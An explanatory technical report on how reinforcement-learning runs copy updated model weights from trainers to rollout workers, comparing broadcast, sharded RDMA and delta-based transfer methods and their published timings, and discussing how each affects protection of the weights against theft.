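# Weight synchronization between trainers and rollout workers in reinforcement learning, and how to keep the weights contained

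## Why reinforcement learning keeps copying new weights to inference machines

A large language model consists of a very long list of learned numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to continue a text. Developers set most of the weights in pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. They then refine the model with further training, much of which is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

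In large runs, some machines use the model to attempt tasks while others adjust its weights. Each adjustment leaves the first group with an outdated model, so the second group has to keep sending it new weights. Engineers call this weight synchronization, weight transfer or refit. It is also a security problem, because anyone who has all the weights can run the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they move weights during training. Most public evidence comes from open-source software, developers who release their weights, and a few companies that have described their runs.

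### One training step

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open-source RL libraries, divides a training step in the company's library, TRL, into seven phases. The software first draws a batch of prompts, say 64 maths problems. Rollout workers, the machines that run the current model, then generate several answers to each problem, perhaps eight, for a total of 512. Each answer is called a rollout, as is the longer sequence of actions a model takes when it uses tools. Reward functions then score the rollouts, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running a program's tests.

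The fourth phase turns scores into advantages. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the advantage of answer *i* depends on how its score *r* compares with the other answers to the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The trainer, the group of GPUs that holds the newest weights, calculates how to change each weight to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. An optimizer applies the change. The trainer then sends the updated weights to the rollout workers, and the next batch starts.

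A run cannot skip that last phase for long. The calculation assumes that the rollouts came from the model under training, or from a recent version of it. Workers that kept their original weights would keep producing the original model's mistakes, which would become less and less useful for training the current model. Engineers measure staleness as the number of updates between the weights that produced a rollout and the weights in training. A little staleness is acceptable, and statistical corrections allow somewhat more.

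### Two programs, two ways of dividing the model

A single program could in principle both train the model and generate its text, but it wouldn't do both well. Training processes finished sequences in bulk and has to store the weights, a gradient for each weight, and the optimizer's running statistics. Generation produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for many requests at once, and needs its spare memory for a cache of the text so far. Developers therefore pair a training framework such as Megatron with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. *Efficient RL Training*, an account of weight synchronization in the open-source framework slime, adds that if the engine runs in training exactly as it will in the finished product, the model's measured performance carries over to the product, and engineers can reuse the tests and speed-ups they have already built for it.

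Neither program can fit a frontier model on one GPU. The H100, a common data-centre chip, comes with 80 GB of memory, and the largest models take up several terabytes. Each program therefore cuts the model into shards, one per GPU, and combines three ways of cutting:

- Tensor parallelism slices individual weight matrices, so that each GPU holds a part of every matrix in a layer.
- Pipeline parallelism keeps layers whole and gives each GPU a different run of consecutive layers.
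- Expert parallelism spreads the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, the alternative sub-networks inside its layers, over different GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Weight Refit with the Reshard Collective* (2026) explains that training and inference make different demands on the hardware, so the two programs usually split the model across GPUs differently. A trainer's shard therefore rarely matches what any inference GPU needs. In the common but crude remedy, the training GPUs reassemble each complete tensor (a block of weights) and send it to the inference GPUs, each of which keeps its own part and discards the rest. A GPU that keeps only one small slice still receives the entire model, piece by piece.

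### Sharing the GPUs or separating them

In a colocated layout, the trainer and the inference engine take turns using the same GPUs. Hugging Face describes weight synchronization in this layout as "essentially free", since at most it rearranges weights in place. But *Efficient RL Training* reports that synchronizing a 30-billion-parameter model on eight shared GPUs took the slime developers about a minute before optimizations reduced it to 7 seconds. Colocation also helps contain the weights, because new versions never leave the training machines. However, those machines must also answer requests from whatever tools and test environments the model is using.

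A disaggregated layout gives the trainer and the rollout workers separate pools of GPUs. Engineers can size the pools independently, but they need more GPUs overall and a channel for sending weights from the trainer to the rollout workers.

A separate choice is whether to train synchronously or asynchronously. In synchronous training, each phase finishes before the next begins, so the trainer is idle while the workers generate rollouts, and the workers are idle while the trainer computes. In asynchronous training, the workers generate a later batch while the trainer learns from an earlier one, and a buffer holds the finished rollouts until the trainer uses them. In the mildest version, the workers are one batch ahead. Asynchronous training requires separate pools of GPUs because one GPU cannot run both jobs at full capacity at once. Training with separate pools can still be synchronous. For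 example, TRL can run its inference engine on dedicated GPUs but halt the trainer until the last answer arrives, then halt both sides during the weight transfer.

### Why long rollouts favour separate pools

Alternating between generation and training works well enough when answers are short. Hugging Face estimated how long one H100 would take to generate the 512 rollouts above with a 32-billion-parameter model, at a measured speed of about 1,200 tokens per second. Generation takes about 14 minutes at 2,000 tokens per answer, but 3.7 hours at 32,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models reach on hard problems. Eight GPUs would cut the 3.7 hours to about 28 minutes if speed grew in proportion, but a synchronous trainer would still be idle during that time.

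Answers to a single problem can also vary in length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. GRPO cannot compute advantages for a group until every answer in it is finished, so a few slow answers can hold up an entire batch.

Rollout times vary much more for agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns. In a post about its Dynamo serving software, NVIDIA (2026) notes that a reasoning rollout may contain a single response, while a coding rollout can involve exploring a repository, editing files, calling tools and running tests. Some of these coding rollouts finish in seconds and others in hours. According to Hugging Face, MiniMax's Forge framework, which trained the model MiniMax-M2.5, handled contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, more than a hundred thousand different agent set-ups and environments, and on the order of millions of samples a day. Stopping all of that work at a common barrier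 for every update would leave a great deal of hardware idle.

Hugging Face reports that every library it surveyed uses separate pools for training and inference and sends weights between them asynchronously. This agreement is weaker evidence for the design than it seems, because Hugging Face chose libraries built around asynchronous training, and its comparison lists one of them, ART, as gathering a whole batch before it trains. Hugging Face's own library, TRL, was still synchronous in March 2026. Avoiding idle GPUs is a better argument for the design, and it applies to closed laboratories as much as to open-source projects. The leading developers probably run their large agentic training in much the same way, though this is a guess.

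### Terabytes per update

The size of a full transfer depends on the number of parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion. In the common BF16 format each parameter takes two bytes, so one copy is about 5.6 TB, enough to fill the memory of seventy H100s. Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, comes to 4.8 TB. NVIDIA, which gives both figures, expects sizes to keep growing. Large runs send weights to many replicas, each a group of GPUs that together hold one running copy of the model. A run that made 1,000 updates to a model as large as K3 and sent the full weights after each one would send 5.6 petabytes to every replica.

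RL with separate training and inference pools moves weights in bulk all day, unlike pre-training or ordinary deployment. During pre-training, the GPUs exchange data constantly within the training cluster, but the weights leave it mainly as occasional checkpoints sent to storage, and there is no separate fleet of inference machines to update. In deployment, the developer copies a finished model to many machines, where it can stay unchanged for weeks or months. In both of these cases, a security team can treat the bulk movement of weights as a rare event that somebody has to approve.

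### What a thief would gain, and who might try

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, explains why weights need guarding. They condense the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into a model. By the figures it cites, GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million to train, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret, and the structure of the weights may reveal it anyway. The developer's usage limits and monitoring don't apply to the stolen copy.

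Two of RAND's reasons for optimism about protecting weights apply poorly to RL. The first is that terabytes of data are hard to steal unnoticed. The second is that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. Weight synchronization, however, routinely copies terabytes of weights between machines. RAND includes additional, less secure copies in its list of 38 attack routes and warns that they can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence.

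RAND's best-known contribution is a scale of five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Storage on servers only; monitoring of copies across the network |
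| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Access only through interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing, which protects data during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

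In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. The upper levels are based on judgements that experts dispute. Some of those RAND consulted believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale also measures only protection against theft and copying, so it doesn't cover an intruder who secretly replaces the weights in transit to the rollout workers.

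The newest evidence on developers' security levels is a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

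The objection suggests that the rating is imprecise more than that it is wrong. In 2025 Anthropic described its security measures as protection against non-state attackers. According to Faisal's summary, its August 2026 risk report states that its safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers with novel attack chains, and that no frontier developer does better. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so how far Anthropic falls short of it depends on how sophisticated an insider RAND had in mind.

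An earlier commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), rated the leading companies slightly more favorably, as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It also credited Anthropic with some measures that belong to SL4 or approach it, such as allowing only approved programs to run and capping outgoing data, although the cap is in the network and SL4 requires one in hardware.

The known incidents do not settle the matter. In April 2026 unauthorized users reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took the weights. A developer loses much less when someone uses its model through an interface than when someone copies the weights.

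The evidence puts the two companies near level 3, and there is no public sign that either could reliably keep out a capable state. Reaching a higher level would constrain the systems that RL depends on. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, who said that better protection would mean isolating systems from external networks, tightening supply chains and restricting employees' access. Those steps could also slow the development of new models.

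## Moving a full copy of the weights inside one cluster

When the trainer and rollout workers are in the same cluster, they share a fast network. In most published tests, each GPU can send or receive about 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. At that speed, a terabyte spread over many GPUs should arrive in a second or two. Yet updates to the largest open models have often taken a minute or more, because the usual method sends the whole model to every GPU and routes most of the traffic through a few network cards. Newer methods send each GPU little more than the shard it will use, which saves time and reduces how much of the model an intruder could collect from one machine.

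### Gather and broadcast

The usual method uses NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. Its operations are collective, which means every member of a group has to call the same operation before the transfer can finish. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues) describes how the inference engine vLLM sets up a fixed-size NCCL group of one training process and all the inference GPUs before training starts. Each update then handles one tensor or bundle of tensors at a time. The training GPUs combine their shards so that one GPU holds the complete tensor, which it broadcasts to the whole group. Each inference GPU keeps its own part and arranges it in the layout its software uses.

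vLLM's *NCCL Engine*, a page of the engine's documentation, adds a refinement: the trainer can pack many small tensors into one large buffer, and rotate two or three buffers to keep data flowing.

Broadcasting complete tensors works however the trainer and the rollout workers each divide the model, because neither program depends on the other's layout. *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes replacing broadcast in the company's own RL software, but says NCCL is still often the best choice for runs that don't need full network speed or a changing set of workers.

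Sending every GPU a full copy of the weights creates redundant traffic. If eight GPUs split every matrix between them, each one keeps an eighth of what it receives. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*, which describes a faster method for the SGLang inference engine, gives the general rule for a model that consists mostly of experts. If *ep* GPUs share the experts and each keeps *P* parameters, a broadcast sends every GPU *ep* × *P* parameters. With 32 GPUs, each one uses only one of every 32 bytes it receives. NVIDIA estimates the payload of one Kimi K3 update at about 11.2 TB, twice the size of the weights, because the gathering and the broadcast each handle the whole model.

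Broadcast also needs memory for tensors that the GPU will mostly discard. One complete expert layer of Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, takes about 30 GB in BF16, and GPUs often have only 80 GB. Because the operation is collective, one slow receiver delays all the others, and one failed receiver can abort the transfer.

### Reading and writing another machine's memory

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) moves data between machines without a group call. A program registers a region of memory with its network card, then gives the address and an access key to a partner on another machine. The partner's card can then read or write that region without involving the first machine's CPU. If the region is in GPU memory, the weights can go from GPU to GPU without passing through CPU memory.

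In a push, the trainer writes new weights into the inference GPUs' memory. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a push system from the AI search company Perplexity. Each training GPU writes directly to the inference GPUs that need its weights, without involving the software on the receiving machines. LMSYS's method is also a push.

In a pull, each rollout worker reads the weights it needs from the trainer's memory. Prime Intellect chose this approach, as did Hao, Hegde and colleagues in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*. The trainer has to keep each block of weights in place until every worker that needs it has read it, so vLLM's workers signal the trainer after their final read. Pulling requires giving workers permission to read the trainer's memory, whereas pushing requires giving the trainer permission to overwrite theirs.

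### Finding out which bytes go where

RDMA moves bytes between addresses, so the system must first work out which trainer addresses correspond to which rollout worker addresses. Broadcast avoids this problem. The mapping is harder than comparing two ways of slicing a matrix, because inference engines also rearrange weights as they load them. For example, vLLM fuses the query, key and value attention matrices into one. Some models have fewer key and value heads than there are GPUs, so two GPUs may need different slices of the query matrix but identical slices of the other two. Llama 4's expert weights have to be transposed and split before each GPU can select its experts.

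Engineers can write these rules by hand. Ant Group's Awex software keeps a table of them for each model and each pair of programs. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeightBridge* that such a table is useless for a model it does not list, and that it fails without an error message if an engine changes how it loads a model. The rollout workers could then be running a scrambled model.

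Prime Intellect and the vLLM developers instead find the layout by running the engine's own loading code at start-up on dummy tensors, which have the right shapes and number formats but contain no data. The dummy tensors record every slice, split and transposition, and the final copy shows where the result belongs. Prime Intellect then cuts the record at the first operation that would create new data. The operations before the cut only select part of an existing block, so the network card can fetch that part directly. The remaining operations, such as rounding to a smaller number format, run on the inference GPU once the bytes arrive. In Prime Intellect's example, a training GPU holds experts 7 and 8 in one continuous block. One inference GPU reads only expert 7 and another reads only expert 8, and each converts its own expert for use.

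The recording fails if the loading code reads actual values, because there are none. WeightBridge, a library that Jiang and colleagues built at Meta, avoids this problem by building a fake checkpoint in which every weight is replaced by its own position in the file. The trainer and the inference engine both load this checkpoint, and WeightBridge then checks where each number ended up. If the same number appears on a trainer GPU and an inference GPU, those two GPUs hold the same weight.

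A 64-bit position number takes four times the memory of a BF16 weight, so WeightBridge loads the numbers in several passes of 8 or 16 bits. It also stores very few of them. Within a copied slice the position numbers *A* rise in regular steps, and the library takes this difference twice:

diff(A)_ij = A_ij − A_(i−1)j − A_i(j−1) + A_(i−1)(j−1)

The result is zero except around the corners of each slice. Each copy operation leaves at most 16 non-zero entries, which are enough to reconstruct the whole map.

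LMSYS avoids most of this work by keeping a copy of an inference GPU's shard in the CPU memory of the training machines. The trainer loads new weights into that copy with SGLang's code, then pushes it to the matching GPUs. The method supports nearly anything SGLang can load, but the copy takes up about 32 GB of CPU memory for each training GPU.

### Planning, sending and converting

A run needs to discover the layouts and plan the transfers only once. Perplexity's controller program collects the name, shape and location of every tensor, then decides which training GPU sends what to which inference GPU, and in what order. Every later update reuses this schedule.

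Planning becomes more important as the number of replicas grows. If every replica gets its shards from the trainer independently, the trainer sends the whole model once per replica. With 16 replicas, Jiang and colleagues found that LMSYS's method took 34 times as long as theirs. In their plan, the trainer sends only one copy, split among the replicas, which then pass the parts to each other. Suppose two machines have two GPUs each, and every GPU needs the complete model. Each GPU receives a different quarter from the trainer and exchanges copies with a GPU in the other machine. The two GPUs in each machine then share their halves over NVLink, which is much faster and does not use the network.

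The inference GPUs have no room for a second set of weights. In WeightBridge's tests, a trillion-parameter model filled more than 60 GB of each GPU and left less than 5 GB for transfers. The systems therefore send the model in pieces, preparing one piece while sending another. Hao and colleagues timed transfers of Qwen3-235B from two training machines to two inference machines, each with eight H100s. Broadcast took 64.72 seconds. A simple sharded version still took 25.02 seconds because the trainer reassembled each of about 37,000 tensors. Leaving the experts in place and gathering other tensors only within a pipeline stage cut the time to 5.61 seconds. Overlapping the gathering, sending and loading reduced it to 3.49 seconds.

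Trainers usually work in BF16, while many rollout workers use FP8, which needs only one byte per weight. Perplexity converts the weights before sending them, which halves the traffic. Prime Intellect and vLLM convert after arrival, which sends twice as many bytes but lets the engine apply its usual conversion.

### Pausing generation

An inference engine cannot safely change its weights during a calculation. Hao and colleagues describe three ways for vLLM to pause for an update. It can abort all unfinished answers, wait for them to finish, or freeze them and resume after the update. Waiting defeats the purpose of asynchronous training. Freezing the answers loses no work, but the beginning and end of a rollout may come from different versions of the model.

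Stopping is harder when a model's experts are spread over many GPUs. The GPUs exchange data at every step, so if one stopped alone, the others would wait for it forever. vLLM therefore keeps every GPU running until all of them have received the request to pause, which it checks every 32 steps.

On a fast network, GPUs stalled for longer when workers received new weights in the background, in CPU memory, than when they stopped generating for a direct transfer. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues measured an average stall of 138 milliseconds per GPU when trainers and workers both stopped for a direct transfer, and 609 milliseconds when both used background copies. The extra copying between CPU and GPU memory took more time than was saved by overlapping the transfer with other work. They expect background copies to be more useful between separate clusters or on slower networks.

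### One second in theory, 3.9 in practice

Prime Intellect worked out how fast a perfect transfer of GLM-5.2 could be. This open-weight model takes up about 1,600 GB in BF16. The company divided it over 64 training GPUs and 32 inference GPUs, each with a 50 GB/s network card. If the weights divide evenly, each training GPU sends 1,600 / 64 = 25 GB and each inference GPU receives 1,600 / 32 = 50 GB. Both happen at once, so the slower side sets the limit:

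T_min = max(25 / 50, 50 / 50) = 1 second

Jiang and colleagues give a more general version for runs with several replicas:

T_min = max(M / B_T, M_v / B_v)

Here *M* is the size of the model, and *B_T* is the trainer's combined sending speed. *M_v* is the amount of data that inference machine *v* needs, counting each weight once, and *B_v* is the speed at which that machine can receive it. The machine with the largest *M_v* / *B_v* sets the limit on the receiving side. Adding replicas does not raise the limit if they pass weights to each other.

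Prime Intellect measured a median interruption of 86.1 seconds with broadcast on twelve H200 machines, including the time to pause the engine, send the weights, convert them to FP8 and resume. Licker and colleagues identify the network card of the first training GPU as the bottleneck in this kind of design. Even a flawless broadcast through one 50 GB/s card would need 32 seconds to send 1,600 GB. Gathering each layer and coordinating the group presumably account for much of the remaining time.

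The first version with RDMA reads took 9.3 seconds. Each inference GPU received about 2.2 times the ideal 50 GB, which raised the minimum transfer time to about 2.2 seconds. Some tensors needed a conversion before the software could split them, so GPUs had to fetch more than they would keep, and the weights outside the experts did not divide evenly. The network cards ran at around 45 of their 50 GB/s. Pausing inference lost more time, because the GPUs were busy generating and could take another 3 to 6 seconds to reach the next check for agreement.

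Prime Intellect then had the GPUs check at every step instead of every 32, and the median fell to 3.9 seconds. At 45 GB/s, 110 GB takes about 2.4 seconds to transfer, which leaves about 1.5 seconds for pausing, final conversions and resuming. More frequent checks might slow down generation, and the company was still measuring that in August 2026.

### Comparing the published timings

NVIDIA reports that its sharded method, Reshard, is 2.7 to 5.7 times faster than broadcast. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Benchmark Records 2.6-Second DeepSeek-V3 Weight Refit* (2026) reports that the refit time for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, fell from 14.9 to 2.6 seconds on H100 systems and from 6.1 to 2.3 seconds on the newer GB200 systems.

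| Source | Model | Training → inference GPUs | Broadcast | Sharded | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | GLM-5.2, sent in BF16 | 64 → 32 | 86.1 s | 3.9 s | Pause, transfer, conversion, resumption |
| Licker and colleagues | Kimi K2, sent in FP8 | 256 → 128 | – | 1.2 s | Preparing and sending, on one training GPU |
| LMSYS | Kimi K2, sent in FP8 | 256 → 256 | 53.3 s | 7.2 s | From the end of the pause request to the resume request |
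| Hao and colleagues | Kimi K2, sent in BF16 | 256 → 128 | – | 7.53 s | Weight synchronization |
| EconoTimes | DeepSeek-V3 | H100 systems | 14.9 s | 2.6 s | Refit |
| Jiang and colleagues | Kimi K2, sent in BF16 | 256 → 256 | about 43 s | about 2.6 s | Average time a GPU stood still |

(The times in the last row are estimates. Jiang and colleagues report ratios, and their formula gives a minimum of about 1.3 seconds for this set-up.)

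The figures in the "Sharded" column are not comparable enough to rank the methods. LMSYS starts timing after the engine has paused, and pausing was one of the slowest steps in Prime Intellect's first version. Perplexity's 1.2 seconds comes from a profile of one training GPU, and that profile has no entry for pausing. Of the 1.2 seconds, reassembling tensors took 518 milliseconds, waiting for other GPUs took 357, and network time that did not overlap with other work took at most 42. Perplexity also sent half as many bytes per weight as the vLLM developers did.

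The layout of the model also affects transfer time. Hao and colleagues moved 7.9 TB, enough for four replicas, in their 7.53 seconds. They calculate that the network alone would need at least 1.25 seconds, but that their software needs at least about 5, because limited GPU memory forces it to receive the trainer's eight pipeline stages one after another. An older result, from August 2025, is not directly comparable. NVIDIA (2025) reduced a DeepSeek-V3 refit from 692.5 seconds to 47.2 by speeding up the exchange of memory handles between programs on the same GPUs, rather than transfers between separate pools.

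WeightBridge's headline figure, a stall time up to 42 times shorter, needs the most care. It comes from a comparison with LMSYS's method on the smallest model tested, which had 16 billion parameters and ran on two machines. In that test LMSYS's method was slower than plain broadcast, although LMSYS had measured it as 1.4 times faster for the same model and layout. For Kimi K2 on 64 machines, which is closer to a frontier run, WeightBridge's stall was 5.4 times shorter than with LMSYS's method and 16.6 times shorter than with broadcast.

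The Kimi K2 results also provide a rough check on LMSYS's reported times. If WeightBridge took about 2.6 seconds, LMSYS's method took about 14 seconds in the same test. That is about twice the 7.2 seconds LMSYS reported for the same layout with half the bytes, so the two results agree well. The broadcast times agree less well, because BF16 took about 43 seconds while LMSYS reported 53 for FP8, which has half the bytes.

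Sharding helps mainly with large models. LMSYS found no gain for a 9-billion-parameter model. For a 30-billion-parameter model, its sharding method was slower than broadcast (4.2 seconds versus 2.5) because loading the weights into the extra copy took longer than the network transfer that sharding saved. NVIDIA's *Weight Refit*, a guide to its NeMo RL software, lists Reshard as the best performer for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

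A whole training run speeds up by less than the transfer does. In an NVIDIA test on 256 GPUs, described by EconoTimes, the transfer time fell from 5.78 seconds to 2.77, and the complete RL step became 12.7% shorter. Some runs lose much more time to transfers, and Jiang and colleagues saw GPUs in one production workload stalled on them for up to 27% of the time. They project that transfer time relative to computing time will grow about 2.2-fold a year if nobody improves the methods, because newer models use a smaller fraction of their weights for each token and GPU speeds are growing faster than network speeds. Any security measure that slows the transfer would then delay training by a larger proportion.

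### What one compromised machine can collect

With broadcast, every inference GPU receives every tensor in full. An intruder who controls one of them can copy the complete model during a single update by saving each tensor before the engine discards the surplus, without breaking into the trainer or finding the other shards. In Prime Intellect's set-up, each of the 32 GPUs receives 1,600 GB per update, a total of 51 TB.

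With sharded transfer, each of those GPUs received about 110 GB, or 7% of the model's size. An intruder would need to control all four inference machines to assemble a copy, assuming that a compromised worker could not read the other shards from the trainer's memory. Developers already want sharded transfer for speed, so this security improvement takes no extra work.

With sharded transfer, each replica still holds a complete copy of the weights, and if a model fits in one machine, that machine still receives all of it. Some sharded systems also broadcast part of the model. NVIDIA's *NCCL Reshard Refit (Experimental)* explains that Reshard sends most of the expert layers, which make up 97 to 98% of a large model's weights, from shard to shard. Attention matrices, embeddings and other small tensors still go to every inference GPU in full. A thief with access to one GPU would get those tensors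 plus one shard of the experts, which is far from a working model.

Large companies may still be sending full copies. NeMo RL still broadcasts them by default when the trainer and rollout pools are separate. Jiang and colleagues also tested WeightBridge in an internal RL framework, presumably Meta's, where every inference machine had been assembling the full model in processor memory before its GPUs loaded their parts. WeightBridge made transfers 6 to 11 times faster. Switching need not take long, since a coding agent added WeightBridge to Miles, an open-source RL framework, in about 25 minutes of working time. Closed laboratories have the same reasons to switch, but there is no public record of which of them have.

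### Workers that join and leave

NCCL groups have a fixed membership. The operator has to rebuild the group to add an inference engine mid-run, and may also have to after a crash. In a run with thousands of GPUs, hardware fails often enough for this to be a nuisance. The fixed membership also prevents operators from adding machines when they become available.

Each RDMA connection involves only two machines, so workers can join or leave between updates. Hao and colleagues tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter model with four replicas and killing one of them at steps 20 and 40. The remaining replicas took over its requests and training continued. After the operators restarted the replica, it rejoined at the next update and received the current weights. Prime Intellect cites NCCL's fixed group as one of its main reasons for leaving NCCL, and plans to add and remove inference machines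 automatically.

The fixed group settles the list of receivers before the run begins, although it wasn't designed as a security measure. Once workers can join and leave during the run, software has to approve or reject each machine's request for the weights, probably with no person watching. A stolen credential or a mistake in that software could add an unauthorized receiver without interrupting the run.

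Transfer can be fast even when the set of workers cannot change. Reshard uses NCCL groups that it sets up once, and WeightBridge plans for a fixed set of workers, yet both send shards at close to the best published speeds. An operator worried about theft could use either and keep the list of workers closed, though recovering from a machine failure would be harder. Jiang and colleagues consider the fixed set a shortcoming and outline how WeightBridge could support changing workers, so a closed list may not remain the default for long.

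## Sending only the changed weights between data centres

A trainer needs all its GPUs on one fast network, but rollout workers can be far away because each replica of the model can generate answers on its own. Large connected clusters are scarce, so a developer may want to train in one and generate rollouts on whatever GPUs it can find elsewhere. Sending new weights to those GPUs is slow, however. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that links between regions or cloud providers typically carry 1 to 10 gigabits per second, while one GPU's network card inside a cluster can carry 400. At 1 gigabit per second, an 8-billion-parameter model (16 GB) takes 128 seconds to send, and a terabyte would take more than two hours.

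Several teams have found that the trainer can send a delta, a file with only the changed weights, and still give the rollout workers an exact copy of the new model. The delta is small because about 99% of the weights that a worker uses are identical before and after a typical RL update.

### Why most weights stay the same

Trainers usually keep a master copy of each weight in FP32, a precise four-byte format, and round it to BF16 for the model's calculations. Rollout workers receive only the rounded version. BF16 has 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the weight. It is 0.0078 for weights between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 for weights between 8 and 16. An update changes the BF16 value only if it pushes the master weight past the midpoint between two neighbours. For a master weight that starts close to a BF16 value, the change has to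 be at least about

|Δw| ≈ |w| / 256

Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) gives the example of a weight of 0.019, for which the threshold for changing the BF16 value is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so its steps are close to the learning rate however large the gradient is. A common learning rate for RL is 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a typical step is about 25 times too small to change this weight's BF16 value. The FP32 master weight keeps each update, and the BF16 value changes once enough steps have added up.

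Hugging Face attributes the 0.019 figure to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), but their paper, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, lists median weights of 0.010 to 0.018 for the five models they tested. The argument still holds, because even for a weight of 0.010 the threshold is 13 times a typical step.

Miahi and Belilovsky also prove that no single Adam step can exceed

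η √((1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂))

where η is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ set how long Adam remembers past gradients and their squares. The limit is ten times the learning rate with the default settings of PyTorch, a common training library, and 1.4 times with the settings that many language-model developers use. Even a step of ten times the learning rate would fall short of the threshold for a weight of 0.010.

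Rounding explains only part of the 99%. BF16 values near 0.019 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart, so steady steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in one direction would change a weight of 0.019 once every 40 updates and a weight of 0.010 once every 20. Each update would then change 2.5 to 5% of such weights, rather than 1%. Many steps must therefore cancel out as gradients change sign from batch to batch. Miahi and Belilovsky give the same explanation, though they have not yet measured Adam's step sizes during training to confirm it.

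### What the measurements found

Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSE, relies on most weights staying the same from one update to the next. They tested this on three Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They trained each model with GRPO for 400 updates on competition maths problems, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and repeated each run with four random seeds. After every update they checked which BF16 weights were bitwise identical to the previous version. On average about 99% were, and every update left more than 98% unchanged, even though about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step.

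The share of unchanged weights also stayed above 98% between versions eight updates apart. It dipped over the first 20 updates, while the learning rate was rising to its full value, then recovered.

Those models are small, but Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPARSERL-SYNC*, found similar results in four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. At least 98% of BF16 weights were unchanged from the first update onwards, and the share soon passed 99.5% in the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model in five ways, including asynchronous and agentic RL, and the unchanged share stayed between 99.3% and 99.4%. In the same runs, more than 99% of the FP32 master weights changed, which is good evidence that rounding is why the BF16 weights didn't.

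For the same reason, the share of weights that change depends on the number format. In one run, Hu and colleagues found that an update changed 2.4% of weights in FP16 (a two-byte format with finer steps than BF16), 0.61% in BF16 and 0.07% in FP8.

The changed weights are scattered across the model. Only 5 to 6% of tensors had no changes, so a trainer cannot save much by skipping whole tensors. Hu and colleagues found that over ten updates, 98% of the expert tensors in their 30-billion-parameter model changed every time, presumably because a large batch of rollouts uses nearly every expert. This is evidence against Ruan and colleagues' expectation that very large mixture-of-experts models would benefit more because each update changes only the experts the model has used.

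### When deltas save less

A higher learning rate makes larger updates, so more weights change after rounding and have to be sent. RL learning rates can't be raised much, because training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests. Pre-training uses learning rates 100 to 1,000 times higher than RL, so sending only the changed weights is unlikely to work for pre-training.

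The number of weights that change at each step also depends on the optimizer and the numeric precision. In plain gradient descent, the step is proportional to the gradient and has no upper limit, so a burst of large gradients could change many weights at once. Miahi and Belilovsky tested only Adam and warn that their results may not carry over to newer optimizers such as Muon. If the rollout workers ran the model in FP32, nearly every weight would change and a delta would be larger than a full copy.

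LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights that developers add to a frozen model, are another exception. Almost all of an adapter's weights change at each update, so Hu and colleagues' software sends adapters whole. This uses little bandwidth because adapters are small and the frozen model never needs resending.

### Finding and packing the changes

The trainer first has to work out which weights changed. Hugging Face's software copies the BF16 weights to CPU memory before each optimizer step and compares them with the new weights afterwards. The company also tried to avoid the copy by predicting the changes from Adam's running averages, but this identified only about 30% of the changes.

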